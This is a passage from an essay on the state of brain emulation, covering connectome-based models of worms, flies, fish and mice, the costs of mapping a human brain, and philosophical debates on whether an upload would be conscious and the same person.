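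Forty years later there is still no faithful emulation of the worm, partly because the map leaves out differences between individual worms and some of the ways neurons signal. White's team combined several worms into one diagram, but later maps show that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

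BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, connects 136 simulated neurons to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The neurons drive the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the sensory input to the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. Its makers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. They also compared the correlations among neurons with recordings from living worms, but this was a limited test because they had already adjusted the synapses to reproduce that kind of activity. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, a class of neuromodulators, although real worms have more than 300 of them.

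### The fruit fly

The fly is the best example so far of deriving behaviour from a brain's wiring. In October 2024, FlyWire, a project in which people correct a computer's tracing of neurons, published the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult female fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing of a neuron took about 19 minutes, compared with about 11 hours to trace one by hand.

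Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a spiking model whose neurons gradually leak charge between inputs. The strength of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = W \, s_i \, n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between them and $s_i$ is $+1$ if neuron $i$ excites other neurons and $-1$ if it inhibits them. The scaling factor $W$ is the same for the whole brain, and it was the only number that the modellers fitted. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis reached about 80% of its maximum rate.

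They then stimulated or silenced particular neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model made 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and cleaning the antennae, and 91% were correct. (Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that describes this result.) The model has only one adjustable number, so it cannot match that many results just by being fitted to them, as a model with thousands might. The wiring must therefore contain much of the information that determines these behaviours.

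However, both behaviours depend on circuits that biologists already understood well. The model also leaves out a lot. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real ones fire spontaneously. It has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons.

Shiu's team built the model from one female's wiring and tested its predictions on other flies, so the tests could not show that it emulated that particular fly. Even genetically identical flies differ in stable ways, such as a preference for turning left or right that lasts for days. Recording one fly's preferences, then mapping its brain and finding the same preferences in the model, would be evidence that the model emulated that individual.

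### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by this brain model. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and starts to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described the system as a complete brain emulation connected to a body.

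The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes the project as a combination of existing models of the fly's brain, visual system and body. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
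2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the mapped connections.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers move the body's 87 joints accordingly, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain down to the body, and Eon uses only a handful. Two of them steer, another sets the walking speed, and a motor neuron starts feeding. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The leg movements come from walking controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies, not from the brain model. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Eon also calls the visual system somewhat "decorative", because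 its activity reaches the brain model but has little effect on behaviour.

The virtual fly cannot learn because nothing in its brain model changes with experience. The strength of each connection depends on a fixed count of synapses. Real flies learn from events such as rejection by a mate. To model this, researchers would need to know how each type of synapse changes with use, which they cannot determine from a map of one dead brain. The model also largely omits hunger and hormones, so the virtual fly responds to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten.

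Two weeks after the launch, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a preprint about a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* explains that the team connected a simulation of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked, even though the simulated wiring came from a worm, which has no legs. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that the brain model is realistic, because the trained network can produce most of that behavior.

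Srinivas Turaga, who studies neural circuits at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon made the connection using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, but Eon's own account mentions only hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. In either case, Turaga is right that the walking proves little.

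His objection is weaker when applied to the fly's choice of behavior. If dust makes the fly groom and sugar makes it feed, the signal has to travel from the right sensory neurons to the right output neurons, and a random network would probably not carry it there. Benjamin Cowley, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggests a comparison with a randomly connected brain. One way to do this is to scramble the connections in Eon's model and see whether the fly still grooms and feeds at the right times. When The Transmitter's article appeared, Eon had not published enough detail for others to judge whether its model was any more accurate than a random network.

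Shiu largely accepted the criticism, saying the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "embodied model" might be a better name. Eon also says the project does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

### From the brain to the legs

The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so it lacks the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that work the legs and wings. This is one reason Eon needed ready-made controllers. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps both the brain and the nerve cord of one male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, 125 million synaptic connections. Greg Jefferis, one of the project's leaders, told Janelia that the map "lets us get from eyes to legs in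 one go".

A modeller could now replace at least some of the trained controllers with the fly's own circuits. Walking would then be a much better test, because the legs would move properly only if the model of the nerve cord was right. A second map, of a female's brain and nerve cord, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a nervous system of coordinated local circuits, which challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally.

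The preprint on the male map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorts the 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, or about 14 neurons per type. If neurons of one type behave alike, this greatly shortens the list of cells to study for an emulation. The map also lets researchers compare the sexes. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that behaviours specific to one sex are rooted in a small portion of the neurons, so an emulation could get nearly all of the wiring right and still get those behaviours wrong.

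### The zebrafish larva

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can watch activity in most of its brain through a microscope. They add a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires. One team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene. But the recording has only about one frame a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such methods are roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. A newer method that detects voltage records 200 frames a second, but it has covered only a quarter to a third of the brain, in one fish.

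The most informative model so far is small. Researchers mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of a fish's brainstem that controls the eyes, and built a simple model from the number of synapses between them. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another team built a simulated fish, and then a robot, that uses sight to hold its position in moving water. They based the wiring on recordings of neural activity, not on a map of synapses.

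The team that made the two-hour recording is also mapping that fish's connectome, which Zanichelli and colleagues expected to be finished around the end of 2026. With a recording and a connectome from the same brain, researchers could start to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They could then apply the method to brains that nobody can record in full.

### The mouse

Nobody can record every neuron in a mouse brain, because tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so. The best data combining neurons' activity with their wiring come from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons over six days, then mapped the same tissue with electron microscopes. Software found 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the long fibres that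 carry neurons' output.

The Allen Institute has modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, most of them simple ones that surround a detailed core. The modellers estimated the connections from measurements on many animals, then adjusted them until the firing matched recordings. Given moving stripes as input, many of the model's neurons responded most to the same angles and directions as neurons in real mice. The model also predicted features of the wiring, some of which other laboratories later confirmed. But a later study found that currents in the model did not match those in real cortex, and the researchers had to change the connections to correct this. The original model had produced roughly the right firing for partly the wrong reasons, which an emulation is supposed to avoid.

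### What the budgets imply

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report, concludes that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. One kind of data, wiring maps, has become much cheaper. The 1986 worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. The summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

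It also sets budgets of 1 billion dollars for a connectome of a mouse and 100 billion for that of a human. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the price per neuron, in dollars, that each budget allows:

$$\frac{10^{9}}{7 \times 10^{7}} \approx 14 \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{11}}{8.6 \times 10^{10}} \approx 1.2$$

At the zebrafish price per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To bring those totals down to $1 billion and $100 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall sevenfold for the mouse and 86-fold for the human. It fell 165-fold between the worm and the fish, so neither target looks absurd.

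But these targets are harder to reach than they look, because mammals have bigger neurons. A mouse brain has about eight times as much tissue per neuron as a zebrafish larva's, and a human brain about 17 times as much. The cost per cubic millimetre would have to fall about 56-fold for the mouse and 1,500-fold for the human.

Much of the expense is in correcting the software's mistakes. Checking the nearby branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours. Correcting a neuron in the human sample, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy, took more than three and a half hours. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 150 million person-years. A recent AI system, PATHFINDER, makes correction 84 times faster on good images, which would still leave nearly 2 million person-years. But if AI keeps improving at this task, most of the labour could disappear.

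Scanning a brain depends on having enough microscopes. About twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in four years, but imaging a human brain within a decade would take around 30,000. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction, which would reduce the total to roughly 20 exabytes, an amount the largest data-centre companies could store.

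### Digital twins

Several groups are using scans of living people to build "digital twins", each a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements.

The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang that proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". On this scale, a model's faithfulness is limited by how fine the measurements behind it are, how much of the brain they cover and how often researchers can repeat them, however many neurons the model contains. No single method does well on all three. Electron microscopy shows every synapse, but only in a dead brain, while magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can cover a living brain repeatedly but cannot show individual neurons.

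The review therefore recommends combining electron microscopy of small samples, statistical maps of cell types, and MRI of an individual's whole brain. This is a sensible way to study disease, but it would not produce an upload. Only the MRI would describe that person's whole brain, and the finer wiring would be a statistical estimate. If memories depend on particular synapses, the model would have the overall layout of the person's brain but not their memories.

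The human model in the table, the Digital Twin Brain, illustrates this. Its makers used scans to estimate how many neurons each three-millimetre cube of brain contains and how likely the cubes are to be connected, then generated 47.8 trillion synapses to fit those estimates. The simulation ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Its simulated scans correlated with real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. The simulation is an achievement in computing, but a vast number of different wirings would fit the same scans equally well.

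Stanford's project departs further from biology. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Some of the data will come from MRI, which tracks blood flow, and some from magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

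A model like this learns statistical patterns in the measurements, and it might predict very accurately how someone's scan will change when they see a face. But an emulation has to get such predictions right by reproducing the causes inside the brain, and scans contain too little information about those causes. If a cubic millimetre contains 100,000 neurons and 1,000 of them are active, there are more than $10^{2400}$ possible sets of active neurons, and a scan that measures only total activity cannot distinguish between them.

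More hours of scanning would not solve this. If Stanford divided its time equally, each person would get 140 hours. An MRI scanner that measured every cubic millimetre of the brain once a second for that long would produce about $6 \times 10^{11}$ measurements, many of them largely redundant. The human neocortex alone has around $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, or about 270 for every measurement.

Even with recordings of every neuron, an AI model probably couldn't work out what causes the activity unless researchers also switched neurons on and off, because different circuits can produce the same activity. Switching neurons off is also a good way to tell an emulation from a statistical model. Researchers can silence a specific neuron in Shiu's fly model and compare the result with a real fly in which the same neuron is silenced. They can't do this with a statistical model of brain scans, because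 no part of it corresponds to that neuron.

### Which obstacles are costs?

More money would remove some of the obstacles to a human emulation without any new discovery. These are the costs of the 30,000 microscopes, the storage, the computer and the correction of errors, which faster or more automated machines would reduce enormously. According to Warwick's announcement, a complete map of human synapses is at present "far beyond technical and economic feasibility". That is true, but the basic method already works on small pieces of human brain, so these obstacles count against near-term feasibility.

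Other obstacles are gaps in knowledge. Researchers have not solved the problem of inferring function from structure. They also don't know the rules by which most synapses change as an animal learns, or how hundreds of neuropeptides combine to affect a circuit. They have no agreed test of whether a model is faithful to a species, let alone to one individual. Human emulation is not yet technically feasible because, even with a perfect map of a person's brain, no one would know how to turn it into a working copy of that person.

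Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain, for physical as well as ethical reasons. If they are right, a human emulation will have to infer function from structure, whatever its budget. Researchers can learn how to do this most cheaply in small animals. The 2025 team estimates that emulating a brain of under a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars at most, far less than a human connectome. It would also test whether a complete map, with the right chemistry added, is enough to reproduce the behaviour of the animal it came from.

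## Whether a working copy would be conscious and would be the same person

Suppose that researchers overcame all these obstacles and built an emulation that behaved exactly as one particular person would have. If it had the normal range of human abilities, it would be an AGI, because AGI is defined by performance. Uploading also requires that the emulation have experiences and be the same person who was scanned. If experience requires living tissue, or if a person is one particular organism, then even a perfect emulation would not be a successful upload, and uploading would be infeasible in principle.

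### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) It concerns a system's functional organisation, which consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do. Chalmers argues that isomorphs have the same experiences, whatever they are made of:

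1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that you have a silicon isomorph called Robot, and that Robot experiences nothing.
2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and produces the same outputs. They do the same to its neighbour, and carry on until no neurons remain. You now have the same make-up as Robot.
3. Your behaviour never changes along the way, because each chip does what its neuron did.
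4. You were conscious at the start and Robot is not, so your experience must either vanish suddenly or fade over many replacements.
5. If it vanishes suddenly, then swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, can wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
6. If it fades, somebody in the middle of the series has faded experience. Call him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees tepid pink where you would see bright red, but he says the shirts are bright red and judges that they are. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences.
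7. Both outcomes are very hard to believe, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

This would show only that Robot has some experience, which might differ from yours. It might see blue where you see red. Chalmers replies by dividing the series into ten stages. Ten changes too small to notice could not take anyone from red to blue, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Surgeons could give you a silicon backup for the tenth of your brain that differs between those stages, with a switch between your own tissue and the backup. Each time they flicked the switch, the apple in front of you would look a different colour to you, but you would not notice the change even while staring at it. Chalmers considered this the stronger of the two arguments in 1995 but has since changed his mind.

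He offers both as plausibility arguments, not proofs. He grants that Joe is logically possible and claims only that we have good reason to think nobody like Joe could exist under the actual laws of nature.

### Is Joe really so hard to believe in?

Searle imagined the same operation with a different result. As chips replace more of your neurons, you find yourself going blind. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that this panic would have to take place somewhere. Your remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are panicking. Chalmers's objection seems right, unless thoughts can occur independently of everything that happens in the brain.

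A better objection is that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, as are patients who have gone blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as yours. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports that the philosopher Ned Block finds this reply question-begging. If Joe's experience has faded and he can't tell, his ability to monitor his own experience has failed, and most people would call that a malfunction. He counts as healthy only if health is purely a matter of functional organisation, which is close to what the argument is trying to prove. The argument also begins by supposing that Robot is wrong when it claims to be conscious, so it needs a reason to trust Joe's judgements more than Robot's. Its reason is that Joe is conscious and Robot is not, so in Robot's case there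 is nobody to be mistaken.

Mogensen's reply avoids Joe's predicament. Mogensen compares the case to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if your experience of the game just is a certain pattern of brain activity, then as chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity, and so whether you are having that experience. You never have a different, paler experience, and there is no definite point at which experience stops.

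This reply has two drawbacks. It requires borderline cases of consciousness, where there is no fact about whether somebody is conscious, an idea many philosophers find unintelligible. Mogensen points out that a sharp boundary is also hard to believe in, because evolution went from single cells to people by small steps. The reply also requires that the parts of an experience cannot occur alone. Otherwise surgeons could replace only the neurons that handle vision and produce somebody who had definitely lost visual experience without knowing it. Mogensen therefore adds that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a pattern across the whole brain.

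The argument from gradual replacement does not refute biological theories of consciousness, because their defenders can accept both implications without contradiction. But they must then accept something odd about the people in the middle of the series. This supports the view that emulations would be conscious, though less strongly than anyone would want before undergoing a scan that destroys their brain.

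### What a simulation might leave out

Searle holds that simulating a process does not duplicate it. He compares consciousness to digestion, which requires real acids and enzymes, and thinks brains produce consciousness through similarly biological causal powers. But a simulated computer, unlike a simulated liver, does the same job as the original. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the comparison with digestion assumes that consciousness is like the liver's work rather than like computation, which is what the two sides disagree about.

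The larger weakness is that Searle doesn't specify which of the brain's causal powers produce consciousness. The brain has many, including the power to generate heat, and nobody can check whether a chip has the relevant ones until they are identified. Chalmers adds that we have no more idea how neurons could produce consciousness than how silicon could. He is right, but the cases are not quite equal, since we know that neurons can produce it.

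Block has proposed a candidate for the missing power. Chandaria and colleagues describe his "meat hypothesis", that consciousness may depend on the mechanism that carries out the brain's functions as well as on the functions themselves. Neurons in our brains signal to one another mostly by releasing chemicals. Comb jellies have an almost entirely electrical nervous system in at least one life stage, and no animal built that way is a strong candidate for consciousness. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because comb jellies also have no centralised brain, which could explain the difference just as well.

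### Integrated information theory

The chips in the thought experiment sit where the neurons sat and affect one another in the same way. An emulation in a data centre is physically quite different, because a few processors carry out a long list of instructions. Chalmers thinks this makes no difference. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, then gradually reducing their number until one of them does all the work and records the state of each neuron on paper. He argues that the experience remains if the marks on the paper preserve the causal organisation.

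Supporters of integrated information theory deny this. They hold that each experience is informative, since it is this one and not some other, and that it is unified. They infer that a conscious system must affect itself as a single whole. A system's present state limits its possible pasts and futures. A quantity called $\Phi$ measures how much of this self-influence is lost when the system is divided into parts in the least damaging way, and it is roughly zero for a heap of sand.

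Chandaria and colleagues describe a network of four on–off units with a $\Phi$ of 391.25 ibits (an ibit is not an ordinary bit). A computer made of 117 units, designed to produce exactly the same outputs, has a $\Phi$ below 6. According to the theory, then, two systems can behave identically but differ greatly in consciousness. Conventional computers are likely to score low whatever program they run, because their hardware works serially, so even a perfect emulation of a brain on such a machine would experience little or nothing.

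The example shows that $\Phi$ does not depend on behaviour alone, but not that $\Phi$ measures consciousness. The computer also uses a different algorithm from the network, so a computationalist could agree that the two might differ in experience. Supporters of the theory must also explain a case like Joe's. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one by one with simulations on an ordinary computer, $\Phi$ would presumably collapse while the patient kept insisting that everything looked the same.

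The theory would rule out uploading to an ordinary computer but not to every machine. Hardware whose parts physically influenced each other the way neurons do could have the same causal structure as a brain, and so the same experience. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore believe in substrate independence but reject computationalism.

### Seth's biological view

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also co-wrote the report by Chandaria and colleagues, develops a biological view in more detail than Searle did. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* he calls it "more likely a property of life than of computation". On his account, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, including its heart rate, blood sugar and hormones, to keep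 it within the limits it needs to survive. We experience these predictions as moods, pains and emotions. On this view, the most basic feelings are part of how an animal stays alive.

This affects step 2 of the argument from gradual replacement. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, the page for an interview with Seth, explains that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too. A chip that handled only signals would not do everything that the neuron it replaced did. Chalmers can say that his principle covers only true isomorphs, and that a replacement that falls short isn't one. But Mogensen notes that the principle would still hold if only neurons and similar cells could have the brain's organisation. In that case, the principle would be correct but wouldn't help anyone who wanted to upload.

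A computationalist would simulate the metabolism as well. Seth could answer that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. They would then disagree about whether feelings depend on staying alive or whether ours merely evolved to help us do so. Every creature we are confident is conscious is alive, but that fits either theory, because until recently only living things processed information in very complicated ways. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

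Seth considers conscious machines unlikely on current trajectories, though he does not claim to have proved them impossible. He thinks they become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or more like a living thing. An emulation would resemble a brain as closely as software can, but it wouldn't be alive, so his view counts against conscious uploads without firmly ruling them out.

### One scan, three outcomes

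Suppose now that emulations are conscious. Ruth goes to a clinic for a scan, and the upload that starts up afterwards remembers her whole life until she lay down in the scanner. There are three versions of the story:

- The scan is harmless. A woman gets up and goes home, while the upload wakes in the computer.
- The scan destroys Ruth's brain, and the clinic starts one upload.
- The scan destroys Ruth's brain, and the clinic starts two uploads at the same moment.

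For Ruth to survive as an upload, it isn't enough that the upload is exactly like her. Chalmers observes that if someone killed you, you would be dead even if your molecule-for-molecule twin was doing well. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, uses the example of two copies of the same book, which share every word but are still two copies. Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity (being exactly alike) from numerical identity (being one and the same thing).

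Philosophers give three main accounts of what makes somebody the same person over time. On biological accounts, a person continues only if a particular brain or organism does. On psychological accounts, a person continues through memories, intentions and character, with each stage causing the next. On closest-continuer accounts, a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough.

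| Account | Harmless scan | Destructive scan, one upload | Destructive scan, two uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Ruth goes home | Ruth dies | Ruth dies |
| Psychological | The woman and the upload both continue Ruth's mental life | Ruth survives as the upload | Both uploads continue Ruth's mental life |
| Closest-continuer | Ruth goes home | Ruth survives as the upload | The uploads tie, so Ruth survives as neither |

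The psychological account has a problem whenever two beings continue Ruth's mental life. If Ruth were both upload A and upload B, A and B would be the same person, which they can't be if A is bored while B is laughing. In *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?*, Weber (2023) makes the same point about the harmless scan, where at most one of the two beings can be Ruth.

Defenders of the account could add that psychological continuity preserves a person only if just one successor has it. But then Ruth's survival depends on whether a technician switches on a second machine, perhaps in another building, even though that changes nothing about the first. The closest-continuer account also implies that Ruth survives if there is one upload but dies if there are two, even though each of the two is just as good as the single upload would have been.

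Cases like this led the philosopher Derek Parfit to a more radical conclusion, that identity is not what matters. On his view, Ruth is not identical to either upload, but she stands to each of them in the relation that makes ordinary survival worth wanting, and having two such successors is no worse than having one. If he was right, uploading could fail to preserve identity and still give Ruth everything she had reason to hope for. Practical questions would remain, such as who owns her house. People who favour uploading also disagree about whether it would be acceptable for a clinic to delete one of the uploads. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, report that some consider each branch a distinct person from the start, whose deletion would be a death, while others think deletion might be acceptable if the memories survive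 elsewhere.

### Would Ruth survive a destructive scan?

The main argument for pessimism comes from the harmless scan. Most people would say that Ruth is the woman who goes home and that the upload is a copy. Weber asks why destroying the original should then "magically elevate" the copy into the real Ruth. The upload and everything that produced it are the same in both cases. A closest-continuer account allows the upload's status to depend on what else exists, but many people find this the hardest part of the account to accept.

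The main argument for optimism again relies on gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines replacing one per cent of a person's brain each month for a hundred months. Any single month's operation seems unlikely to kill the patient, and if none does, the same person survives to the end. One could shorten the process to hours, keeping the patient awake and continuously conscious throughout, and then to minutes and seconds. Replacing everything at once is the limit of this series, and it isn't obvious why only the limit should be fatal.

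Hauskeller thinks all arguments of this kind are fallacious. Water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid for a while but eventually freezes, and the self might likewise survive many replacements and then be gone. He is right that a series of small changes can hide a sharp break, so these arguments are not proofs. But we can see water freeze and explain why it does, whereas he offers no reason to expect a break at any particular point in the replacement of a brain. If undetectable breaks are possible, they might also occur in ordinary life, as the brain replaces its own molecules.

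Hauskeller's stronger objection to scanning is that only information can be copied, and a self is not information. He thinks a self is more like the reader of a book than the book, and two people absorbed in the same page are still two people. He is responding to an example from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which a man called Jack acquires one implant after another and finally has his whole brain scanned into a computer. Hauskeller objects that this last step copies Jack, while the earlier ones preserved him. That is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's story, but the hundred-month version has no such step. The difficulty with Hauskeller's own view is that he does not explain what keeps a self the same over time. If a mind exactly like mine could belong to somebody else, I can't rule out that a different self replaced me last night while I was asleep.

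Chalmers thinks the pessimist should reply that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced over years, or even minutes, is plausibly the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is not. On this view, Ruth could survive gradual uploading but not a destructive scan, even if both produced identical software.

Piccinini considers conscious brain simulations implausible, and thinks it simply false that anyone's mind would survive as one. Hauskeller thinks copying would very likely end the self. Weber would risk uploading only if he knew his body was about to fail. Chalmers leans towards optimism and is reasonably confident about gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. His caution seems about right. There is a good case that a person would survive gradual replacement, but the argument for surviving a scan depends on an account of identity that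 gives strange results once there are two uploads of the same person.

### Why asking the upload would not help

The obvious way to find out would be to ask the upload. It would say that it was conscious, and that it was Ruth. But an emulation faithful enough to be worth asking would say this whether or not it was true, because it reproduces whatever in Ruth's brain would have made her say it. In terms of probability, let $C$ be the hypothesis that the upload is conscious and $R$ its report that it is. Then

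$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

A faithful emulation makes the report in either case, so the first fraction on the right equals 1, and hearing the report should not change your opinion. The same reasoning applies to its claim to be Ruth. The emulation would also repeat the scanned person's opinion of uploading. One practitioner surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for uploading would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a doubter would be distressed to learn what it was running on.

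Hauskeller says that whether an emulation would have a mind is an empirical question, which we could answer by building one and seeing what happens, but it is hard to know what he expects to see. Chalmers admits that the experiment with the switch would be pointless because the patient is bound to report that nothing changed. He also predicts that people will stop doubting once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He may well be right that their doubts would fade, but every theory predicts the normal behaviour, so it cannot settle whether these friends and relatives are conscious.

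A person could not settle both questions by being uploaded. If the upload experienced nothing, nobody would be there to notice the failure. If it was conscious, it would know that it was, but it could not prove this to anyone else. It still would not know whether it was the person who was scanned, because it would have the same memories even if that person had died and it was someone new.

Indirect evidence might be more informative. Researchers could test theories of consciousness on people, whose reports we already trust, and apply the most successful theory to emulations. These tests could favour one account of the brain's organisation over another. They would not help with Block's question about function and mechanism, because every human brain has both the functions and the biological mechanism, so experiments on people cannot separate them.

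### How philosophers and practitioners answer

Surveys have asked philosophers about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive and 31% the view that you would die. Their answers followed their theories of personal identity fairly closely. Of those who favoured a psychological account, 67% chose survival and 22% death, compared with 12% and 70% of those who favoured a biological account. McKenzie and colleagues report that death was slightly ahead in a later PhilPapers survey, by 40.1% to 35.2%, in results that appeared in 2023.

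These figures probably overstate how many philosophers would expect to survive a destructive upload. The teletransporter produces a living human body, so someone who thinks consciousness needs biology can still expect to survive it.

People who work on preserving brains are more hopeful. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to complete a questionnaire, and 22 replied. Of these, 13 mostly or fully expected an ideal emulation to be a genuine revival with continuity of experience, and 3 leaned that way, a total of 73%. Even in this group, which has reason to be optimistic, five people (23%) took or leaned towards the opposite view, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny, and the organisers recruited it through conference speakers and their professional networks, so it is weak evidence of what scientists in general believe.

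The question is already practical for these practitioners and their clients. As Chalmers points out, anyone who arranges to have their brain preserved can leave instructions about what to do with it. Someone who expects to survive a destructive scan might ask to be uploaded as soon as the technology works, while someone who doesn't would do better to ask the custodians to wait until they can revive the brain itself.

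## How disputes about dates depend on the sense of "feasible"

A predicted date for uploading or AGI is a claim about near-term feasibility, but people often defend one with evidence about feasibility in another sense. Most people who argue about these technologies want a date. Someone whose brain is in storage can wait, so whether uploading will ever work matters much more to them than whether it works in 2060 or 2260.

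### "Soon" and "never"

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that "this exponential growth will lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010", according to the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous catalogue of failed forecasts. He meant growth in computing power, which did occur. By 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner could perform more operations per second than one common estimate for the human brain. But computers in 2010 still lacked humanlike abilities, because nobody knew what program to run on them. Moravec had some evidence that human-level AI was tractable, but he inferred that it was coming soon without asking whether anyone could specify a route to it.

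The opposite mistake is to infer "impossible" from "not with present methods". The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that for decades most scientists had considered it virtually impossible to understand how 86 billion neurons connect and change, let alone to mimic them, but that they now think human brain emulation will happen and only the date is uncertain. It credits the change to faster computers, better microscopes, software for tracing neurons and AI. Better tools can't change the laws of nature, so if better tools were enough to change scientists' minds, their earlier judgment was only about the tools they had. In a smaller and clearer example from the institute, scientists long thought it impossible to map the wiring of a piece of mouse visual cortex together with its activity, but a team that included the institute has now done it.

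(The institute offers no evidence of what most scientists believe about human emulation, and a survey of neuroscientists, described below, found much more doubt than "when, not if" suggests.)

### Possible, but not yet

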